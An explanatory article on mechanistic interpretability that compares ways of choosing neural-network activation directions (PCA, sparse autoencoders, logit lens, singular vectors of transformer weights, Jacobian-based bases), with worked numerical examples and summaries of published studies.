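# Choosing a neural network's activation directions by what later weights respond to

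## Activation directions and the case for letting later weights choose them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results on. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. They form a vector in activation space, which has one coordinate for each neuron in the layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, try to identify the information in such a vector, for example that the text mentions a colour or that a bracket is still open. To do this, they must split the vector into meaningful parts, and they disagree about how. One family of proposals picks the directions in activation space that the network's later weights respond to.

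In a space of d dimensions, any d directions form a basis if none of them is a linear combination of the others. Every vector then has exactly one set of coordinates. The neurons give one basis, and rotating it gives another. Changing the basis loses no information, and rewriting the following weights to match keeps the network's outputs identical. The outputs alone therefore cannot be used to determine which basis is right.

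Each coordinate has a read direction and a write direction, which can differ. The read direction is the vector whose dot product with the activation gives the coordinate's value. The write direction is the change in activation that alters this value and leaves the other coordinates fixed. Suppose we describe a pair of activations (x1, x2) by the two values x1 and x1 + x2. The read direction of the first value is (1, 0). Raising that value by one while keeping the sum fixed requires lowering x2 by one, so the write direction is (1, −1). When the basis vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the two directions are the same.

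Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* why it is harder to choose a basis for the residual stream than elsewhere. Inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. No such operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, so a meaningful direction there may point anywhere.

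### Neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoders

The simplest choice of activation directions is the individual neurons. Barez and colleagues describe a neuron that would make this choice succeed. Its activation is large when the current token is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing that activation shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Early studies found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes the same problem with attention heads, which move information between token positions. Researchers therefore speak of features instead of neurons. The survey defines a feature as a structure in activation space whose activation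 predicts a concept and causally affects how the network expresses it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes its directions from a layer's activations. It uses the eigenvectors of the activation covariance C, the matrix of variances and covariances of those activations over a set of inputs. The eigenvectors are perpendicular, and PCA orders them by the variance of the activations along each. PCA cannot return more directions than the activation space has dimensions, which Sharkey and colleagues give as a key reason the method has fallen out of favour for language models.

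That limit matters if the superposition hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular for features that are rarely active together. For example, three features can share two dimensions. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the layer had enough neurons for every feature.

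A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train on a layer's activations to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder D holds a dictionary of directions, one per entry of z, and rebuilds the activation as Dz. In the standard version, training minimises the average of ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises large entries in z. Many of the resulting directions have a much clearer meaning than single neurons do. However, Sharkey and colleagues report that when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry dictionary, the model's loss worsened to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. The directions also vary from run to run. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse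 Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an experiment on Llama-3-8B in which two SAEs, trained on identical data from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their features. This variation makes it hard to regard the directions as the network's own.

Neither the covariance C nor the standard SAE objective contains a term for the weights after the layer. Sharkey and colleagues see this as a general weakness of the field, which has studied activations much more closely than the weights that act on them.

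### Reading a direction by its tokens

Once researchers have a direction, they need a way to interpret it. In language models, they usually list the words it promotes. The model's last matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, turns the final residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's logit is the dot product of its row of W_U with the stream. In the largest GPT-2 model, W_U has 50,257 rows, one per token, and each row has 1,600 numbers, one per coordinate of the stream. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied the same matrix to the stream at the middle layers, as if the computation stopped there, and called the method the logit lens. The results often made sense. For example, after the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer favoured "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive".

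The same multiplication works for any direction v. One computes W_U v, sorts the vocabulary by score and reads the top of the list. If the list begins with "Paris", "French" and "Lyon", one names the direction "France". The bottom of the list is also informative, because moving the activation the opposite way along v raises the scores of those tokens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports both ends of the list, but uses a more elaborate set of token directions than the rows of W_U.

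The logit lens applies a matrix made for the last layer to activations from earlier layers, and nostalgebraist points out that the results need not be meaningful. Each layer could rotate the vector before doing anything else, and the model would compute the same outputs while the lens showed nonsense. In practice, each layer adds a correction to what it receives, which tends to keep the same basis in use from one layer to the next. The logit lens relies on this. *U-Space* (2026) describes the lens as treating every layer between the activation and the output as the identity, and where that approximation is poor, the list of tokens is misleading. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

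The logit lens is already a crude measure of downstream response, because it includes the direct path from a direction to the output words. But it leaves out everything the layers in between compute from that direction, in effect treating those layers as the identity. The Jacobian lens (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*) replaces the identity with an average derivative of those layers.

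### The argument for downstream response

If the aim is to explain how a network computes its output, a feature should matter to that computation. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, therefore look for "computationally-relevant features", meaning those relevant for downstream computation. Someone who only wants to detect a property doesn't need this requirement. Barez and colleagues describe simple linear classifiers that recognised hidden backdoor behaviour from a model's activations almost perfectly, and a classifier can do this whether or not the model uses the direction on which the classifier relies.

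The next premise is that a direction matters only if later weights respond to it, because activations affect the output only through those weights. If activations can change along a direction without changing anything that later layers compute, it is a null direction, and an explanation of the output can leave it out. In a transformer, "later" has to include all the remaining layers, because the residual stream can carry a direction past a layer that doesn't respond to it to one that does.

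The remaining premise is that the variance along a direction does not show whether later weights respond to that direction. A very small network demonstrates this. One layer has two activations, x1 and x2, which are uncorrelated and have mean zero over the inputs. Their variances are 4 and 1, so C = diag(4, 1). The next layer has three neurons, which receive x1, x2 and x1 + x2, so its weight matrix W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

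PCA uses only C, not W. The eigenvectors of C are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 4, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue 1, so PCA ranks the x1 axis first, with 80% of the variance. Yet a one-unit step along x1 changes the three neurons by (1, 0, 1), and a one-unit step along x2 changes them by (0, 1, 1). Both changes have length √2, so the next layer responds equally per unit to two axes whose variances differ by a factor of four. Its strongest and weakest responses are along the right singular vectors of W, which lie along neither axis. However, x1 typically moves twice as far as x2, so it changes the neurons more in total. Every sensitivity-based method therefore requires a choice between measuring the response per unit and measuring it per typical movement.

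No such reply is available in the extreme case, where no neuron reads x1. Suppose the activations stay the same but the three neurons read x2, 2·x2 and −x2. C is unchanged, so PCA still ranks the x1 axis first, with 80% of the variance. Yet moving x1 from −100 to 100 would not change what the next layer computes. An analyst who kept only the leading principal component would discard x2, the only coordinate that affects the next layer.

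The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Delisle and Tan measured ten language models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single principal component. The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component. Variance is therefore a poor measure of how much content a direction carries. But the model does use this component, because massive activations help to steer attention towards particular tokens, and earlier work found that removing the weights that produce them can badly damage a model.

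*Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) trained outside classifiers on the leading principal components of an image network's layers. In the latter half of the network, the components needed for 90% of the classification accuracy held only 20% to 40% of the variance. Most of the variance there added little, though in intermediate layers some low-variance components did help one type of classifier. An outside classifier shows what information a layer contains, but not what the network uses. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a case study that tests use more directly, favours PCA. It kept the first few principal components, set the others to zero and ran the rest of the network on the result, which preserved most of the performance. So the directions with the most variance are often the ones the network uses. The case for letting later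 weights choose the directions requires only that the two can differ, and how much they differ in a given network is an empirical question.

If the premises hold, directions should be chosen by downstream response, or at least null directions should be excluded. But the directions with the strongest response may not mean anything to a person. Every nonzero weight matrix, even one made of random numbers, has an input direction to which it responds most. Barez and colleagues also allow that a network may consistently reuse concepts for which people have no word.

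Turning the argument into a method requires further assumptions, which are more open to doubt than the argument itself. Most of the methods measure response by derivatives, so they assume that the effect of a very small change represents how the network uses a direction. Suppose that a neuron in the example outputs x1 − 3 when x1 exceeds 3 and zero otherwise. For any input with x1 below 3, the derivative is zero, even though the neuron responds to larger values of x1. With a variance of 4 and a normal distribution, x1 exceeds 3 on about 7% of inputs. A derivative at one typical input would therefore miss the neuron, and an average over many inputs would record it as weak.

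The methods also assume that a feature is a single direction, but Sharkey and colleagues consider the claim that all features are one-dimensional to be refuted. A position on a circle, for example, takes two coordinates, so no single direction captures it. Even a direction that works well may be only one of the ways a model represents a feature. Barez and colleagues give this warning about directions that steer a model towards or away from refusing requests.

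Finally, a basis can give separate directions to at most d features, where d is the layer's dimension. Bushnaq and colleagues openly assume that the layer has no more features than this. They consider that a layer may be in superposition, or may have at most d features that lie along directions other than the neurons. They test the second possibility because superposition makes for a more complicated account. If superposition is widespread in language models, no basis can give every feature its own direction, however well it reflects the later weights.

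### Three tests of interpretability

People can mean different things when they call a direction "interpretable", and a direction can pass one of the following tests and fail the others.

The weakest test is whether people can name the direction from its top tokens or from the inputs on which its value is highest. People are good at finding themes in short lists, so a name is better evidence when several people choose it independently. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. They also suggest comparing any method against baselines such as random directions, single neurons and principal components.

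The name should also predict the direction's value across its whole range, which is a harder test. The twenty passages with the highest values may all be about France, while those with middling values are recipes and computer code. The name "France" then describes only a small part of what the direction responds to. The imaginary "blue" neuron passes this test because its value is high on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere.

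The third test is whether changing the direction changes behaviour in the way its name predicts. The experimenter adds a multiple of the write direction to the activation, or removes the direction's contribution, and runs the rest of the network. A direction chosen for its downstream response should have some effect, so it passes only if it has the predicted effect and little effect on unrelated behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may have used a direction even if the behaviour survives its removal, since the same information may reach the output by another route.

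## Singular vectors of weight matrices

The most direct way to find the directions that later weights respond to is to analyse the next weight matrix by itself. The singular value decomposition (SVD) does this exactly for one matrix, and it needs no input data. It writes a matrix W as a sum of terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v lie in the space of the activations that W receives, and the vectors u lie in the space of its outputs. Within each set, the vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The singular values σ are never negative and by convention run from largest to smallest. Given an activation x, each term multiplies the dot product v·x by σ and outputs that amount of u. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* also describes the vectors as input directions paired with output directions.

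In the layer's activation space, each v is a read direction, and the matching write direction is v itself. Textbooks call the v's right singular vectors and the u's left singular vectors, but papers that write activations as rows swap the two names. "Read direction" for v and "output direction" for u are safer terms.

In the small network with two activations and three neurons, W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The read directions are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values:

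WᵀW = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The 2s are the squared lengths of the responses to a unit step along x1 or x2. The 1s are the dot product of those two responses, which is nonzero because the third neuron takes both activations as input. The eigenvectors are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2, at 45 degrees to the x1 axis, with eigenvalue 3, and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, at −45 degrees, with eigenvalue 1. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues, √3 (about 1.73) and 1. The response is strongest when x1 and x2 increase together, because their effects on the third neuron add up, and weakest when they move in opposite directions, because those effects cancel.

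Dividing Wv by σ gives the output directions, u₁ = (1, 1, 2)/√6 and u₂ = (1, −1, 0)/√2. For the activation (3, 1), the dot product with v₁ is 2√2, and scaling by √3 makes the first term (2, 2, 4). The dot product with v₂ is √2, and the second term is (1, −1, 0). Their sum is (3, 1, 4), which is what the three neurons receive.

If the neurons instead read x2, 2·x2 and −x2, the singular values are √6 for the x2 axis and 0 for the x1 axis. The x1 axis, which PCA ranks first, is therefore a null direction of the matrix. However, singular values measure the response per unit of movement, so rescaling the activations would change both the ranking and the directions.

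### The matrices inside a transformer

A transformer layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head has four weight matrices, which work in pairs. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one token position attends to another. If r is the residual stream at the attending position and s is the stream at the attended position, the attention score is rᵀΩs, where Ω is the product of the transposed query matrix and the key matrix (QK). The value and output matrices determine what the head copies from the attended position, and their product (OV) maps one stream vector to another. The MLP's input matrix maps the stream to a larger set of hidden neurons, and its output matrix maps those neurons back to the stream.

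| Matrix | What it reads | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|
| QK product | The stream at both positions, one with u and one with v | A single attention score |
| OV product | The stream at the attended position | The stream at the attending position |
| MLP input matrix | The stream | The hidden neurons, before the nonlinear function |
| MLP output matrix | The hidden neurons, after the nonlinear function | The stream |

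The QK product is unusual because both sets of singular vectors are read directions. Each term of its SVD adds (r·u)σ(v·s) to the attention score, where r is the activation at the attending position and s is the activation at the attended position. A term is large only when r has a large component along u and s has a large component along the matching v.

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head projects it down to 64. Each head's QK and OV matrices are therefore 768 × 768 with at most 64 nonzero singular values. The OV matrix maps the other 704 input singular directions to zero, though other heads and the MLPs may well respond to them.

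Only singular vectors on a side of a matrix that reads from the residual stream show what the weights respond to. The output directions of an OV or MLP output matrix show what a component adds to the stream, and later layers may not respond to it. Studies of singular vectors often treat read and output directions alike because both lie in the residual stream. They also usually leave out the normalisation that a transformer applies to the stream before each block reads it.

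### Singular vectors as lists of words

Researchers can list the tokens that a direction promotes whether it comes from an activation or from a weight matrix. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites Dar and colleagues (2023), who interpreted weight matrices in vocabulary space, and Millidge and Black (2022), who did the same with singular vectors. For example, each hidden neuron of an MLP has a column of output weights with the same dimension as the residual stream, and the tokens that the column promotes sometimes share a theme. Millidge and Black found that most individual neurons' lists mixed unrelated themes. They reasoned that the directions a matrix amplifies most would be better units.

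They studied the GPT-2 family, chiefly GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They decomposed the OV products and both MLP matrices, and read the tokens at both ends of each singular vector's list. Both ends matter because an SVD does not fix the sign, so replacing u and v with −u and −v leaves the matrix unchanged. In one head of a late layer, separate vectors listed words for writing, recording, newspapers and social media. In another head, fire and ice appeared at opposite ends of a list. The vector with the largest singular value usually listed only very common words at one end and very rare ones at the other. Some heads yielded punctuation or nothing recognisable. Random Gaussian matrices gave no themes.

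The method failed on QK products. Millidge and Black suspected that these matrices mostly handle syntax and position, which a list of words describes badly.

To measure how many directions had a theme, they spent about six hours labelling the first 40 read directions of every MLP input matrix in GPT-2 medium, 960 in all. They accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. The accepted share rose with layer depth. It was low for the top-ranked direction, higher for the next ones and lower again further down the ranking.

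They then automated the work with GPT-3. They prompted it to propose a theme for a list of tokens, or to answer that there was none, and then prompted it again to check the proposal. Among the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large, the share that passed both steps rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones, and averaged about 70–80%.

These figures are rough. Millidge and Black report that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, which the checking prompt only partly corrected. They had no agreed set of correct labels and sometimes preferred the model's judgement to their own. The automated labels also showed no decline with rank, which they call a major inconsistency with their hand-made labels. The comparison with random matrices was by eye, so it does not show how often GPT-3 would have found themes in random lists.

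The labels also describe only top tokens, which are the weakest of the three tests of interpretability. Another of their experiments suggests that a list of top tokens leaves out much of a singular vector. When they converted a vector's top tokens back into a direction, its cosine similarity with the original was only about 0.5, where 1 means that two directions coincide. They could not explain the loss.

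The editing test is closer to a causal test. Subtracting σuvᵀ from a matrix removes one singular term and leaves the others untouched. Millidge and Black removed the "fire" term from a late attention head and gave the model a prompt that called for the word "fire". The probability of "fire" fell much more than when they removed other terms, and removing the "ice" term raised it. The effect matched the term's name, but removing one term from one matrix rarely changed what the model did overall.

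*The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) extended the SVD to the convolutional layers of image networks and projected each layer's activations onto the singular vectors. Davis Brown, who worked on that project, reports that the top direction was systematically harder to interpret than the rest. In VGG-16, an image classifier, it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture common to many classes. Other directions were sometimes easier to interpret than single neurons. In both kinds of network, the top direction corresponded to something widespread rather than specific. *From Weights to Concepts* later applied the SVD to the value-output matrices of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It describes each singular vector with a sparse and coherent set of concepts, again without running the model on any data.

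### Unstable vectors, co-occurring words and redundancy

Readers of Millidge and Black's work raised several objections, including one about the mathematics of the SVD. When two singular values are equal, the matrix determines only the plane that their singular vectors span, so any rotation within that plane gives an equally valid SVD. When the values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the vectors by a large angle.

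For example, suppose the third neuron in the small network has weights (0.01, 0.01) instead of (1, 1). The singular values are then almost identical, and the read directions still lie at 45 and −45 degrees. Changing the third neuron's weights to (0.01, 0) moves the read directions onto the x1 and x2 axes. This change of 0.01 in one weight rotates the basis by 45 degrees but barely changes the matrix's outputs.

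The critic's objection was based on a graph in which most singular values of an OV product looked alike. Millidge and Black replied that the graph's scale was misleading. Their new plot showed the 64 nonzero values declining roughly exponentially, with neighbouring values far enough apart that they did not expect instability. This answers the objection for the heads they plotted, but they reported that the singular values of the MLP matrices follow a power law, so the ratio between neighbouring values approaches one further down the list. Later MLP directions should therefore be less stable than earlier ones. This could be one reason why the hand labels became rarer with rank, though the network may instead use those directions for less.

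Another reader compared the word lists with latent semantic analysis, an older technique for searching documents that counts how often each word occurs in each document and takes the SVD of the table of counts. The resulting directions often have clear themes too, even though the table contains only counts. A themed list may therefore show only that certain words occur together in the training text. The random-matrix control rules out the possibility that the unembedding matrix would produce themes from any direction, but not the possibility that the trained weights have absorbed co-occurrence statistics. The reader also allowed that much of what people call semantic processing may consist of such associations. Millidge and Black described the themes in early layers as loose clusters of associated words, such as those typical of news articles.

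Millidge and Black attributed the small effect of the edits to redundancy, since many layers seemed to do similar processing at once. A reader suggested removing all the interpretable directions, or all the uninterpretable ones, and comparing the damage. Millidge and Black had not tried this and expected either removal to break the network.

They also conceded that the network might use some mixture of several singular vectors, which their method could not detect. An analyst could rebuild the matrix from any set of perpendicular directions with the same span, so a better test must show that the singular vectors describe the computation more simply than a rotated set does.

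### Signals between attention heads

The clearest tests use indirect object identification (IOI), a task that researchers had already traced through GPT-2 small. The model reads a text such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The researchers had found "mover" heads, which copy a name to the output, and "inhibition" heads, which stop the mover heads from attending to the repeated name. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) used the SVD to find the signal that passes between these heads.

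They started from the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021 to measure how much of one matrix's output another matrix reads. For an earlier matrix A and a later matrix B, the score is ‖BA‖ / (‖B‖‖A‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score was too noisy to use on whole heads, because pairs of heads known to interact scored no higher than random pairs.

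Merullo and colleagues therefore replaced A with a single term of its SVD. For one term σuvᵀ, where u is an output direction of the earlier head, the score simplifies to ‖Bu‖/‖B‖. This is the size of the later matrix's response to a unit step along u, divided by the matrix's overall size, so it can be used to select the output directions that later weights respond to most strongly. In the small network, ‖W‖ is 2. An earlier component that wrote along (1, 1)/√2 would score √3/2, or 0.87, while one that wrote along (1, −1)/√2 would score 0.5.

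The signal became much clearer in the real model. One term of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's terms for its connection to mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant term. Merullo and colleagues removed these terms one at a time and measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the highest-scoring term generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, though removing head 7.3's term alone had little effect.

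They then set an inhibition head's output to various points along its dominant output direction, using 200 prompts in which the correct name came first half the time. Moving the output one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the text, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second, regardless of which names were there. Random heads and other singular terms did not have this effect. The direction therefore passes a causal test, though a list of its top tokens would not have suggested that it distinguishes the first name from the second. They found no comparable low-dimensional signal for heads that communicate through the keys of later heads.

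The composition score uses only weights, so it cannot show which directions matter for a particular text. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), Franco and Crovella split the attention score that a head computes on an actual input into its singular terms, (r·u)σ(v·s), and looked for the few that accounted for most of it. They used these terms to trace the IOI circuit across all heads and layers of GPT-2 small. The SVD gives each head a fixed set of directions, but they found that which of these matter depends on the input.

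### When singular vectors match features

It is not obvious why a head's singular vectors should match features, since singular vectors have to be perpendicular and features don't. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a toy model where they could observe the features directly. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and also operate one attention head. They trained the head to attend when one chosen feature was present at the attending position and another at the attended position.

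After training, Ω had one large singular value, whose singular vectors u and v matched the first and second chosen features. These two features had also become perpendicular to all the others, which reduced interference when the model reconstructed its input. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs that the head had to recognise, all the features in those pairs matched singular vectors. So the features can adapt to the head during training, as well as the head to the features.

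They also proved a result for features that are not spread evenly. Suppose the head should respond to a single pair of features, x₁ at the attending position and y₁ at the attended one. Let X be the matrix whose columns are all the features that can occur at the attending position. Then u is proportional to (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁, and the corresponding formula holds for v. If the features point equally in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity and u lies exactly along x₁; otherwise u and x₁ point in different directions.

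Two features in two dimensions, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (1, 1)/√2, give (XXᵀ)⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 3]], so u points along (1, −1). Its dot product with x₂ is zero, which lets the head detect x₁ without reacting to x₂. But its cosine similarity with x₁ is only 0.71, so the singular vector u, which is the feature's read direction, differs from the feature's write direction, x₁. Adding u to the activation would increase the amount of x₁ and decrease the amount of x₂.

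To judge how much this matters in practice, Franco and colleagues estimated how unevenly GPT-2's features are spread, using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as a stand-in for the features. They then made the toy model's features similarly uneven. The average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75, even when the unevenness was near the highest they had found in GPT-2. Correcting the singular vectors with XXᵀ improved the match, but this requires knowing the features or estimating them from data.

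The true features of real language models are unknown, so they tested the match indirectly. If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few singular terms should account for a head's attention. They examined heads from the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, a small model with published training checkpoints. They decomposed the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens into singular terms. In Pythia, the number of terms needed to reach the full difference fell during training, typically to between one and four by the end. The remaining terms are not necessarily zero, because positive and negative terms can cancel, but a separate measure of sparsity that does not allow cancellation showed the same trend.

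In a control experiment, randomly rotating the singular vectors while leaving the singular values unchanged removed the sparsity. This comparison, which the word lists lacked, shows that for these heads the singular vectors give a simpler account of attention than an arbitrary basis with the same singular values. The result covers selected heads on one task, and some of those heads were much less sparse than others.

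The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. How strongly a matrix responds to a direction is therefore a poor guide to how much that direction matters on a given input. Keeping only the top few singular vectors of these heads would have discarded much of what they compute.

### Selecting directions by task

If singular values don't identify the important directions, researchers can instead learn which ones a task requires. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed the QK, OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and gave every singular term a multiplier between 0 and 1. They trained the multipliers to preserve the model's predictions while suppressing as many terms as possible. For the OV and MLP matrices, the suppressed terms received activations from an altered prompt, which kept the inputs to later layers realistic.

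The experiments used IOI and two other tasks. In the pronoun task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". In the greater-than task, it completes the year an event ended, which must be later than the given start year. The KL divergence measures how much the reduced model's predictions differ from the original's, and zero means no difference.

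| Task | Terms suppressed | KL divergence | Accuracy, reduced / full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is strong, but an exact-match score of 0.33 on the greater-than task is hard to reconcile with the claim that the loss is minimal. Ahmad and colleagues state that their selection preserved predictions much better than keeping the largest singular values or using a random SVD baseline, but their results table has no figures for either comparison.

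Several terms in head 9.6 seemed to have separate roles. One responded to the first token of the text, another gave positive scores to names and negative scores to verbs such as "went" and "gave", and a third responded to names, especially on their first mention.

The pronoun task also shows that a direction's word list can mislead. One OV direction in the last layer promotes "herself", "Her" and "she", and its singular value of 22 is more than twice that of the other listed pronoun directions. Its tokens make it look like a "she" direction, but its average activation is 0.77 on prompts about women and 0.76 on prompts about men. It therefore cannot help the model choose between "she" and "he", and the learned multiplier suppressed it almost completely. The multipliers kept a direction one layer earlier that has a similar word list and a singular value of 9, but an average activation of 0.65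 for women and −0.27 for men.

To test causation, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of the gender directions with their averages for the opposite gender. Without amplification, this changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". All predictions changed in both cases when they multiplied the effect by five, and their claim of perfect control depends on that amplification. They added the change to the final residual stream, where only a normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain, so a large enough change along directions whose word lists consist of "he" or "she" will shift the predictions of those words. The unamplified result is more informative because it shows that these directions contribute substantially to the choice of pronoun, and much more for one gender than for the other.

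### MLP weights and bilinear layers

For MLPs, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes using singular vectors instead of sparse autoencoders and other trained models. It divides the weights into "Detector-Effector Units", in which one singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how much of a paired vector the unit outputs. It then measures each unit's direct contribution to a prediction. In experiments on the GPT-2 family, the method identified the dominant pathways with far less computation than methods that require training. It also has no reconstruction error, because the singular terms add up to the original weights, but any rotated basis would also reconstruct the weights exactly.

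The SVD of an MLP's input matrix shows which directions have the largest effect on the hidden neurons before the MLP applies its nonlinear function. If that function then sets the neurons a direction affects to zero, the direction has no effect on the MLP's output. Which neurons it sets to zero depends on the input, so no single matrix describes the whole MLP.

A bilinear layer avoids this problem. It multiplies the stream x by two matrices, G and H, and multiplies the results together entry by entry. An output matrix then combines the products. Many recent language models use a similar gated layer, but pass one of the two factors through a nonlinear function first. A bilinear layer omits that function, so each of its outputs is a weighted sum of products of two dot products with x.

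To analyse the layer, one chooses a direction p in its output, such as the direction that promotes a particular word. Let gⱼ and hⱼ be the rows of G and H, and let cⱼ be the weight with which hidden unit j contributes to p. The amount of p in the output is then

Σⱼ cⱼ(gⱼ·x)(hⱼ·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = ½ Σⱼ cⱼ(gⱼhⱼᵀ + hⱼgⱼᵀ).

Q is symmetric, so it has perpendicular unit eigenvectors eᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the chosen output is exactly Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)² for every input x. Computing the eigenvectors and eigenvalues requires only the weights. Eigenvectors with large positive eigenvalues are input directions that strongly increase the output, and those with large negative eigenvalues strongly decrease it. Because each term is squared, x and −x give the same output unless the layer also has bias terms.

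In the small network, let both G and H equal W. If the chosen output is the sum of the three hidden units, it equals x1² + x2² + (x1 + x2)², and Q is WᵀW. The eigenvectors are the read directions at 45 and −45 degrees, with eigenvalues 3 and 1. For the activation (3, 1), both forms of the calculation give 26. If the chosen output is instead the first hidden unit minus the second, it equals x1² − x2², and the eigenvectors are the x1 and x2 axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The layer's important input directions therefore depend on the chosen output, which an SVD of W alone would not reveal.

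The exact form covers only one bilinear layer. Two in sequence compute products of up to four dot products, which one symmetric matrix can't describe. An ordinary MLP has no such form even for one layer. Near a particular input, however, any smooth network behaves approximately like the matrix of its derivatives at that input, which also has singular vectors.

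## Bases built from Jacobians and gradients

The Jacobian J of a network at one input is the matrix of first derivatives of some later values with respect to a layer's activations. It has one row for each later value and one column for each activation. A small step v in the activations changes the later values by approximately Jv. For a single linear layer, J equals the weight matrix W at every input, so W alone determines which directions produce the largest response. For a nonlinear function, J varies with the input.

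In the small network from earlier, three neurons receive x1, x2 and x1 + x2. Now the first neuron passes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that outputs zero below a threshold and rises with slope one above it, while the other two stay linear. The threshold is 2.56, which x1 exceeds on about 10% of inputs if it has a normal distribution with variance 4. On those inputs, J equals W and the strongest response is at 45 degrees to the x1 axis, as before. On the other 90%, the first row of J is (0, 0), so JᵀJ is [[1, 1], [1, 2]] and the strongest response is at about 58 degrees, even though the weights are the same.

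### Two ways of averaging

To get one basis for the whole layer, an analyst has to combine the Jacobians of many inputs. Averaging J gives the mean Jacobian, and averaging JᵀJ gives the sensitivity matrix M. For a unit vector v, vᵀMv is the average of ‖Jv‖², the mean squared response to a unit step along v. The eigenvectors of M are therefore perpendicular directions ranked by mean squared response.

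The two averages can give very different results. Suppose a later value is the absolute value of x1, and x1 is positive on half the inputs and negative on the other half. The derivative is +1 on the first half and −1 on the second, so its mean is 0 and x1 is a null direction of the mean Jacobian. But the mean square of the derivative is 1, so the response in M is as strong as it would be for a neuron that copies x1.

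In general, M equals the mean Jacobian's transpose times the mean Jacobian, plus a term for how much J varies between inputs. In the gated network, the mean Jacobian has the rows (0.1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the two matrices are:

- from the mean Jacobian: [[1.01, 1], [1, 2]]
- the sensitivity matrix: M = [[1.1, 1], [1, 2]]

The difference of 0.09 is the variance of a gate that is open on 10% of inputs. M has eigenvalues of about 2.65 and 0.45, and its top direction is at about 57 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for W. The mean Jacobian's top direction is at about 58 degrees. The two directions nearly agree here because the gate sometimes sets a derivative to zero but never reverses its sign.

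The mean Jacobian, however, retains which later values change and whether they rise or fall, while M has no entries for the later values. The Jacobian lens assigns a direction to each word, so it needs a mean Jacobian. The local interaction basis uses a sensitivity matrix computed on whitened activations.

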